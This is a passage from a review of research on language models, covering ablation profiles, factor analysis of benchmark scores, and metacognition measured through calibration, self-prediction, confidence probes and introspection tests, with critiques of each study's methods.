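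| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Knowledge recall | 0.086 | Spatial, 0.094 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive | 0.068 | Quantitative, 0.069 |

The last two rows are close to a match. For CommonsenseQA, commonsense reasoning tied for the lowest score of the ten abilities. The other benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), and HumanEval and MBPP (both programming).

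Kim and colleagues conclude that labels such as "math" and "logic" are too simple. Alternatively, the ablations may not have removed the abilities they were named after. After losing its "quantitative reasoning" parameters, Llama still solved 74.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 77.3% before, so it could still reason about quantities. One could check this explanation by testing whether each ablation hurts performance on new questions about its own ability more than on questions about the other nine, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

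The differences are also small. For GSM8K, the gap between knowledge recall and quantitative reasoning corresponds to about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the paper reports no error margins. Some scores don't match the published accuracies. Ablating contextual recall lowered accuracy on NQ-Open from 17.9% to 12.0%, which gives an AIS of 0.33, but the paper lists 0.088. The paper also reports that some ablations raised accuracy on LogiQA by one to two percentage points, but the lowest AIS for LogiQA, −0.0098, implies a rise of at most 0.7 points.

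Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They measured how similar the models' profiles were on a scale from 0 to 1, and treated the average of 0.64 as broad agreement because it exceeds 0.5. But random profiles would average nearly 0.8 with the formula as printed, so 0.64 is not evidence of agreement unless the researchers calculated the similarity differently.

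### What damage to shared parameters looks like

All ten sets of questions were multiple-choice and written by the same model, so the important parameters for each set probably include some that help Llama read a question and choose an option. If so, the ten ablations remove some of the same parameters.

Suppose ablating arithmetic parameters gives an AIS of 0.20 on a mathematics test and 0.02 on a history test, and ablating history parameters does the reverse. Each set of parameters then matters mainly for its own subject. If both ablations instead give about 0.11 on both tests, they have more likely damaged something the two subjects share.

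MBPP comes close to this second pattern, with an AIS between 0.092 and 0.132 for all ten abilities. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that programming requires a broad set of skills, but damage to shared parameters would produce the same scores. HumanEval, the other programming benchmark, had a much more uneven profile. Its AIS ranged from 0.047 for deductive reasoning to 0.328 for semantic relationships, but it seems unlikely that deduction is the ability programming needs least.

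More severe damage is easier to recognise. When Kim and colleagues zeroed the top 1.024% of all weights, including those in the attention blocks, the model collapsed whichever ability they targeted. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 10.2% when they targeted contextual recall and to 9.0% when they targeted quantitative reasoning. One problem asked how long someone walks in five days if she works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes every hour. The original model correctly answered 200 minutes. With only MLP parameters removed, the model wrote a fluent solution that ended in 12,000 minutes. With weights of all types removed, it repeated calculations without reaching an answer.

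Disabling very few components can make a model collapse. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models and reports catastrophic failures when such neurons are masked. On a benchmark, this would look like a loss of every ability at once.

Fluent output makes a collapse unlikely but does not rule out milder shared damage. Researchers could measure that damage by ablating random parameters, matched for layer and size, and subtracting the effect. They could also report how much the ten sets overlap and ablate only the parameters that belong to a single set. Benchmark Profiling includes neither control. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) shows that such a separation is feasible by distinguishing parameters that matter for every language from those that matter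 for one. It also included a random ablation when it compared the models with brain recordings.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that models have specialised parts. It looked for the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. Ablating neurons selected for language disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. When neurons for physical reasoning were ablated instead, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. General damage can't easily explain both results. However, some neurons served several domains.

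### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis starts from the scores of many models. Psychologists developed it to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In its simplest form, a model's score on test j, expressed in standard deviations from the average, is

zⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

Here f is the model's value on a hidden factor, the loading λⱼ is how strongly test j depends on that factor, and eⱼ is whatever is particular to test j. If one factor is enough to explain why scores on different tests correlate, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

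Suppose the scores of many models have these correlations:

| | Reading | Algebra | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Algebra | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Programming | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

Loadings of 0.9 for reading, 0.8 for algebra and 0.7 for programming reproduce all three correlations, since each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for reading and algebra). The factor explains about 65% of the variance, which is the average of the squared loadings, (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49)/3. With more tests, one factor often can't reproduce every correlation. If algebra scores were correlated with geometry scores, and reading scores with grammar scores, but the two pairs were unrelated, we would need two factors.

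Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than expected from random data. One factor remained, which they call a general capability factor. It explained 75% of the variance, and its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

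This factor need not be an ability. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, which is enough to produce a general factor even if the skills improve for different reasons. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a similarly dominant factor in 19 reasoning and language tasks. Model size alone accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor, and controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers rarely publish the size of recent models, but release date can be used instead. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor on a leaderboard from July 2026.

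The number of factors also depends on the data and the rule for keeping them. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept eight factors for 60 models and 44 tasks, partly because they required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. In Zhu's data, the standard rules supported only one factor. Three factors still predicted held-out benchmarks slightly better than a simple average of the other scores did, at least with the best-fitting methods, so a single factor can dominate without capturing every difference between the models.

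Both kinds of study include GSM8K. Maimon and colleagues found that it loaded most highly (0.46) on a factor they named specialised domain knowledge, followed by one they associate with precision (0.39). Benchmark Profiling also ranked knowledge above quantitative reasoning for GSM8K. The agreement is suggestive, but the name may not describe the knowledge factor well, because language models helped to name the factors and the benchmark that loads most highly on this one is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

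### Tests designed to separate abilities

If ordinary benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, tests built around separate abilities might reveal more. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology into a benchmark called NeuroCognition:

- **Raven's Progressive Matrices**, for abstract reasoning. The model has to complete a three-by-three pattern.
- **Spatial Working Memory.** The model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that it can rule out.
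- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test**, for cognitive flexibility. The model has to work out a sorting rule from feedback, then notice when the rule changes.

Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took the NeuroCognition tests. Their average scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, so NeuroCognition largely reflects the same general differences between models. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97.

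The picture version of Raven's matrices is the clearest exception, as its scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the general average. Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and GPT-5 28%, while people solve about 81%. Scores on this test did correlate with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, at 0.87, although only six models had results on both.

Low scores on the picture tests are less clear evidence of weak abstract reasoning or memory. Nine of the ten models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, had perfect scores on the easy text version of the box search. When Grok 4.1 Fast received only pictures, it scored 0.014, and about 51 of its 64 guesses named boxes that did not exist. The researchers classify such errors as failures to read the display, which is an auxiliary task demand. The models also received a full history of their moves, so they did not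 have to remember anything in the way people must.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning more finely. Its benchmark, CogProbe, covers five capabilities and 16 operations, such as factual recall, classification, logical deduction and analogy. The division comes from ACT-R, a theory that splits human cognition into separate modules. Four cognitive science specialists judged whether each question required only the intended operation, and the researchers kept questions on which at least three agreed.

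Cui and colleagues describe the capabilities as orthogonal, or independent of one another. Expert agreement shows that the questions appear to need different operations, but not that models' abilities vary independently. The study tested four models, far too few for a factor analysis. One result suggests that the scores also depend on something other than the named operation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.247 on classification in English but 0.856 in Chinese and 0.866 in Spanish, even though the Chinese and Spanish questions were translated from the English ones. A problem with the answer format or the scoring seems more likely than an inability to classify in English.

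### Why a general factor and separate parts can coexist

Factor analysis describes differences between models, whereas ablation describes what happens inside one. In people, arm length and leg length go together because some people are bigger than others, but arms and legs are still separate limbs. The same can be true of a model's abilities, as in this invented example:

| Model | Arithmetic | Grammar |
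| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 40% | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 70% |
| Large | 80% | 90% |
| Medium, without part A | 10% | 69% |
| Medium, without part B | 59% | 15% |

Across the three intact models, the two scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences. Yet the medium model uses part A for arithmetic and part B for grammar. The scores may rise together because the larger model has better versions of both parts.

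If every model reads English equally well, factor analysis can't detect that skill, because it causes no differences between their scores. Ablating the parts responsible would still lower every score. So MBPP's even profile is not evidence for a general factor, nor does a general factor show that models have a central reasoning mechanism. The shared core that Liu and colleagues report for UniCog cannot settle this either, because it describes an overlap between written solutions.

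The two methods would conflict only if they led to different predictions about the same thing. For example, if two benchmarks depend on the same specialised parts of a model, models that score unusually well on one for their size and release date should also score unusually well on the other. Researchers could test this by removing the effects of size and release date from the scores of many models, then checking whether scores on benchmarks with similar ablation profiles are still correlated. If they aren't, the ablation profiles may be specific to the few models studied, or may mostly reflect damage to shared parameters.

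## Metacognition measured by behaviour

A benchmark score shows how often a model is right, but not whether the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. This ability is part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. It matters because a doctor who consults a model, for example, needs to know which answers to check.

### Calibration, sensitivity and efficiency

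Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. The numbers are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 27 points |
| 30% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 30 points |

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of right answers. If this model were perfectly calibrated, nine in ten of its answers at 90% confidence would be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the answers:

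ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19

Sensitivity is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Psychologists call the answer a type-1 judgement and the confidence in it a type-2 judgement, so the AUROC for this comparison is called the type-2 AUROC. Suppose a model gives five right answers, four with 90% confidence and one with 60%, and five wrong answers, one with 90%, two with 60% and two with less. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes 25 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has higher confidence and 0.5 if the two tie. Each right answer at 90% scores 4.5 across its five pairs and the one at 60% scores 3, so the AUROC is (4 × 4.5 + 3)/25 = 0.84.

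A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If the model in the example gave the same answers but always with 50% confidence, its ECE would be 0, because half the answers are right, and its AUROC would be 0.5. If it gave confidences of 99%, 98% and 97% instead of 90%, 60% and 30%, its AUROC would still be 0.84, but its ECE would be 0.48. Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix, because with enough labelled answers we can measure how often the model is right when its stated confidence is 97%. If its confidence is always 50%, no conversion of that number can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

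Sensitivity also depends on how good the model is at the task itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, offers a correction. If the task is to judge statements as true or false, the model's ability is

d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if they made full use of the evidence behind the answers. The ratio of the two, meta-d′/d′, measures efficiency and is called the M-ratio. If meta-d′ is 1.4 in this example, the M-ratio is 0.7, so some of the evidence behind the answers does not reach the confidence ratings. A ratio above 1 means that the ratings draw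 on evidence that the answers did not use.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence taken from output probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. The two ranges come from different models, so they only suggest that information is lost when a model puts its confidence into words. One likely reason is that the ratings are coarse. In one study the survey describes, over 75% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values, and a 0–20 scale gave better metacognitive efficiency.

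### Asking for a number

The simplest test is to ask the model how confident it is. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked both before and after the model answered, with 1,800 questions in each of three domains. These are the AUROCs for confidence stated before answering:

| Models | Facts | Mathematics | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
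| Five open-weight models, up to 32 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Ratings given after the answer were usually better, especially for mathematics. This would be expected if the model can find mistakes in its written solution, as any other reader could.

Models can get better at reasoning without getting better at metacognition. A survey by Liu and colleagues reports that Sha and colleagues found long reasoning improved models' performance but made it harder for them to assess their own answers. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model had the highest sensitivity. Training small models on the written reasoning of large ones also lowered their sensitivity. All these tasks involved manipulating digits, so the results may not hold for other tasks. However, the survey also cites Barkan and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting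 whether they would succeed at a task.

By contrast, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, cite a study in which models that reasoned step by step were better calibrated, even without special training in reasoning. These findings are compatible because reasoning can bring average confidence closer to average accuracy without making wrong answers easier to identify.

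### Questionnaires and tasks in AwarenessBench

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, built a benchmark with 14,381 test items, one part of which covers metacognition. Its three tasks have equal weight:

- **Meta-monitoring.** The model solves a problem that includes irrelevant conditions, then lists the conditions it used. Only problems it solved correctly count.
- **Meta-evaluation.** The model answers 453 difficult questions and states its confidence. The score is 1 − ECE.
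- **Meta-reporting.** The model rates how well 18 statements describe it, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). They come from the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale, a questionnaire for people. One is about recognising and accepting one's limitations.

Li and colleagues chose the questionnaire partly because it allows a direct comparison with people, and they treat higher ratings as evidence of better metacognition. But the task does not check whether the ratings are accurate, so a model could get the top score by answering 5 every time. People rating themselves can at least draw on memories of what they have done, whereas a model may only give the ratings that a thoughtful person in its training text would give.

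The other two tasks have right answers, but a model can use shortcuts on them. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence gets a perfect score for meta-evaluation, even though it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In meta-monitoring, the scoring key lists the conditions that the problem requires. A model can find these by analysing the problem again, without any record of how it reached its answer.

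Li and colleagues tested 18 models and compared them with 36 people, who answered a smaller set of 153 questions. The best model slightly outscored every group of people overall, but in metacognition the weakest group scored 18.1% higher than the median model. This comparison is hard to interpret because a third of the metacognition score comes from unchecked self-ratings. Models with higher overall scores also tended to have lower meta-monitoring scores, so a model can have a high overall score but be weak at meta-monitoring.

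### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model's prediction about its own behaviour is easier to check than a self-rating, because researchers can observe what the model does. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school-level mathematics problem whose answer is 623. Both models solved it, but when the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models said no when asked whether the added statement would change their answer.

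The benchmark has nine such tasks. In others, the model predicts its full output, its chance of answering correctly, or how often its output will have a certain feature. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code for a small programming problem would call one of several built-in functions, such as `max`. Of five code samples, one did. Zeng and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

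Raw scores can be misleading here. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". The researchers therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that knows only the overall frequencies:

skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

Skill is the model's score minus the dummy's score. A model that scores 0.96 where the dummy scores 0.95 has a skill of 0.01, while a model that scores 0.70 where the dummy scores 0.50 has a skill of 0.20. On this measure, models showed some ability to predict their own behaviour but were far from perfect. Several smaller models predicted changes in their answers with more skill than some of the strongest models.

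Zeng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train models from three open-weight families to predict their own behaviour. The training raised the models' average skill at this and led to some improvement on tasks outside the training. The researchers also tested how well predictions transferred between models, and concluded that the gains might not come from privileged access. For instance, a model could learn that misleading statements often change language models' answers, which would help it predict other models as much as itself.

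### Choices that reveal confidence

Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, so researchers let them decline a hard test or bet on their answers. The same approach works with language models and doesn't depend on how well they put confidence into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses it in a Delegate Game. The model sees how often a teammate answers correctly, then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers.

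To delegate well, the model must distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose the teammate is right on 60% of the questions in each half of a test, while the model is right on 90% of the first half and 20% of the second. The model would score 55% alone, and the team would score 60% if the model delegated everything. If the model answered the first half and delegated the second, the team would score 75%.

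Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on four sets of factual and scientific questions. The main measure was the correlation between a model's choice to answer a question and its success on the same question in an earlier test, controlling for features such as the question's topic and length. The highest correlation was 0.3. Many models had a significant correlation on some sets, but few had one on all four.

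Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. For models whose output probabilities were available, Ackerman also used entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several options. The correlation between entropy and the models' choices reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures, so current ones may do even better.

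These correlations rarely led to good decisions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another. This may be partly because some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. A model with good information about its own chances could still fail the game because of this bias.

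Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it answered earlier, but not its answer. A message says that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To change its answer on purpose, the model has to work out what it would normally say. Ackerman compared how often each model changed its answer with how often it did so when the message said only that its response had been lost.

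Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Ackerman could not explain the increase by random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise on either set of multiple-choice questions. Models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, even though someone who imagines their own answer should find it easiest to avoid one they are sure they would give.

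### Stated and decoded confidence on the same questions

A probe trained to predict whether an answer is right also produces a confidence score. Several studies have compared such decoded confidence with stated confidence on the same questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did so for EF-8B, a model that forecasts events. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites another comparison, by Cacioli. The AUROCs are:

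| Source | Questions | Stated | Decoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kale, five open-weight models, before answering | Facts | 0.61 | about 0.72 |
| | Mathematics | 0.59 | about 0.64 |
| | Logic | 0.56 | about 0.65 |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, EF-8B | Forecasts | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Cacioli, cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency* | Various | near 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The decoded values for Kale are approximate because each is the sum of the average gain on held-out questions and the average for all questions. The probes' advantage was similar (0.07 to 0.15) after the models had answered.

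EF-8B's stated confidence was worse than the probe's only in calibration. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and its expected calibration error was 0.093, against 0.044 for the probe. The two scores were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe had learned from labelled examples how often forecasts come true, and someone with the same labels could have corrected the stated probabilities. So this result gives no reason to think the activations contain information that the stated confidence lacks.

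Kale's probes ranked answers better than the model's stated confidence did, but stated confidence is a weak score, and a model's behaviour provides others. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* notes that the entropy of the output probabilities also separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. To establish hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, a probe would have to beat that score too. Kumaran and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, a probe on the activations just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59, below the 0.62 for output probabilities. Elsewhere their paper gives 0.81 for Gemma's output probabilities, which would put the probe even further behind.

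*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines why the confidence models state matches their accuracy so poorly. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weights of the two probes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents its accuracy but does not use that information when it states its confidence.

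Scores from orthogonal probes can still correlate, so orthogonal weights do not prove that the two signals are unrelated. Another method, which compares average activations for high and low values, gave a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response. The relationship therefore depends heavily on the prompt and the measurement method.

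Miao and Ungar then built a system that reads the accuracy estimate from the activations and steers the model's stated confidence to match it. The system reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This helps users, but the model itself does not learn to use the estimate. Displaying the probe's score next to the answer could achieve much the same.

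Fine-tuning could change the model itself. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that reflects how consistently it gives the same answer. The preregistered version failed. A modified version worked, but it needs a fresh test because the researchers devised it after the failure. Liu and colleagues describe more encouraging work in which rewarding models for metacognitive accuracy brought their expressed uncertainty closer to their underlying uncertainty. Neither approach trains the model directly on the probe's score, so a model that improves may still not be using the signal the probe found.

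### Does the decoded signal drive choices?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence influences what it does. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured the models' confidence from their output probabilities. In a separate run, the models stated their confidence. The researchers then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

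GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers measured its confidence before it could abstain, so the choice cannot have influenced the measurement. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, and an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

Even so, abstaining helped GPT-4o surprisingly little. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on those it chose to answer. Its output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If it had answered only the questions with the highest confidence, its accuracy on them would have been roughly 94%, assuming the scores are normally distributed. The model's choices therefore reflected its confidence but did not use most of the information in it.

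Steering gives more direct evidence about causes. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers computed a vector from the difference between trials with high and low confidence. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when they subtracted the vector at full strength, and 7.0% when they added it.

The vector may not represent confidence in the ordinary sense, though. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, on prompts that offered both. A direction that raises the probability of options 1 to 4 relative to option 5 would fit this definition equally well. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But the model abstains exactly when option 5 is the most probable, so that shift is almost the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain. A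 vector taken from prompts without an option to abstain would be a better test.

Probes of the activations also explained 58% of the variation in confidence from output probabilities and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. In all four models, each kind of confidence helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. Stated confidence is therefore related to what the models do, although it is worse than output probabilities at identifying right answers.

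Once the researchers accounted for the two kinds of confidence, what the probe could still decode about correctness predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, almost exactly chance. Something related to confidence probably influences whether this model abstains, but there is no sign that abstention depends on information about its errors beyond what its outputs already show.

### Judging the question or judging oneself

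As with the probes on factual questions, a model's confidence may reflect how hard the question is rather than anything about the model itself. Its training text contains plenty of evidence about which subjects people find difficult.

Ackerman tried to separate the two by asking models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Combined with features such as the topic, these estimates often predicted whether a model would delegate a question at least as well as its own earlier success or entropy did. Some models also used the wrong cues. For example, they were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. The correlations of up to 0.3 and nearly 0.5 were calculated after controlling for such cues, but the controls may have missed some.

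Kumaran and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs with the options in different orders. This is a good control for GPT-4o because it removes the question's general difficulty for that model and leaves the model's confidence on one particular occasion. It is a weaker control for Gemma, whose own success rates correlated with GPT-4o's at only 0.44. A question that is easy for GPT-4o can be hard for Gemma, and Gemma might detect that difficulty from the topic alone. The researchers repeated the steering analysis with Gemma's own success rates and got similar results, but that analysis has the problem with abstention described above.

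A stricter behavioural test would compare two models' confidence on the questions on which they disagree, as Ashuach and colleagues did with probes. If each model is more confident when it is the one that is right, its confidence must contain information specific to that model.

Even a clear success would have two possible explanations. The model might have a second-order representation, a state that represents how reliable another of its states is. Alternatively, it might weigh several candidate answers against the option to abstain, and abstain whenever none of them is strong. Kumaran and colleagues consider the independent influence of stated confidence consistent with the first explanation, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out others. Both mechanisms can produce the same answers, ratings and choices, so telling them apart requires evidence about the model's activations.

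## Whether models can report and control their own activations

A more direct test of metacognition is to measure one of a model's activations and ask the model about it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which a person watches a signal calculated from their brain activity, such as a score for fear, and tries to change it. People can learn to change the signal even if nobody tells them what it measures.

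The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations at one layer over all tokens to get a vector h̄, then calculated how far it points along a chosen direction w:

a = w · h̄

The label is 1 if a is above the median for all sentences and 0 if it is below. With a direction that separates moral from immoral behaviour and a median of 0, some invented sentences might give these results:

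| Sentence | a | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I returned the wallet I found on the bus. | 2.1 | 1 |
| I hid my colleague's keys before her interview. | −1.4 | 0 |
| I watered my neighbour's plants while he was ill. | 0.9 | 1 |
| I blamed my brother for the broken window. | −0.8 | 0 |
| I gave an old man my seat. | 1.6 | ? |

The model never receives w or a. The researchers instruct it to give a 0 or 1, "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence", and to work out the rule behind the score. They then ask it to say something, fill in the first sentence as its reply, and add that sentence's label. They repeat this for every example, but leave out the label after the last sentence and check whether the model gives a higher logit to 0 or to 1. Here the correct answer is 1.

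### Which directions models can report

Ji-An and colleagues compared directions with and without a clear meaning. They found the moral direction by fitting a probe to the ETHICS labels. The other directions were principal components. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most between sentences, the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Most of these overlapped little or not at all with the moral direction.

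In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples. It rose fastest for the moral direction, where it levelled off at a higher value than for the principal components. The model was better at reporting components that explain more variance. Its accuracy was always well below that of a classifier with direct access to the activations.

Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activation space, which they call the "metacognitive space". They estimated its size from experiments in which the model had to change its activations along a given component. They divided the effect on that component by the average effect on all measured components. The ratio averaged above 1 for components up to number 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512, so they estimated that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096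 for an activation in Llama-3.1-8B.

This estimate is based on seven components. The researchers also derived the components from only 600 sentences, which can define at most 599 directions. Component 512 is therefore near the end of the list and probably reflects chance features of the sample more than anything the model regularly computes. A failure to control it is weak evidence about the limits of metacognition.

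### Conflicts between stored and supplied facts

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report how strongly they consider each of two answers while reasoning. It tested this because a reader cannot easily tell how strongly a model considers each answer, but can easily tell whether a sentence describes moral behaviour. The study took questions that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B normally answer correctly and added a false claim. For example, one prompt attributes to Encyclopedia Britannica the claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, then asks who made it. The model has to choose between its stored answer (Nissan) and the one in the prompt (Fiat).

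To measure how strongly the model considers each answer, the researchers used a score called Belief Dominance:

1. They let the model reason in writing and recorded its activations at each token and layer.
2. They inserted each activation into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue the text.
3. They counted how often the answer's name appeared in the continuation.

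If "Nissan" appears for 600 of 2,000 activations, its Belief Dominance is 0.3, and "Fiat" is scored separately. The method counts any activation that yields the name as a sign of the belief, even if the model mentions Nissan only to reject it, but such rejections were rare.

The researchers sorted the scores into low, medium and high. They showed each model 30 labelled questions, ten per level, and asked it to predict the level for new questions. Accuracy was between 42% and 54%. They compare this with a chance level of 33%, but the three levels were not equally common in the test. Always choosing the most common level would have been right about 56% of the time in at least one of the four tests, based on the scores they report for that strategy. When all levels count equally, the models still beat chance, but by less.

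The researchers also intervened. They took an activation from which the second step produces the supplied answer and added it while the model processed the question, leaving the text unchanged. The share of questions for which the model reported a high level changed as follows:

| Reported level | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High for the supplied answer | 17% | 47% | 7% | 24% |
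| High for the stored answer | 35% | 23% | 36% | 5% |

On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the reports moved by an average of 0.52 in the expected direction. An activation for an unrelated name moved them by only 0.09, so the effect is not just a reaction to any disturbance.

### Guessing the labels from the text

A person can fill in the missing label in the first table without looking inside a model, because 1 seems to mean good behaviour in the examples and giving up a seat is good behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether such guessing could explain the results.

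They trained probes on the input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer. These vectors contain no information about what the model computes later. For labels based on the first principal component, the probes matched or outperformed Llama-3.1-8B when given the same number of examples, and the results for other components were similar. Even a direction without an obvious meaning can correlate with something visible in the text, such as its topic or length.

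For Belief Dominance, the probes received only the embeddings of two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". They had no access to the question, the false claim or its source. With equal numbers of test questions at each level, the accuracies were:

| Source of the prediction | Llama, stored answer | Llama, supplied answer | Gemma, stored answer | Gemma, supplied answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
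| The model's own report | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Probe on the subject and the supplied answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the two answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect simple properties such as how common a name is. A model may recall facts about a famous company more easily than facts about an obscure one, regardless of the claims in the prompt.

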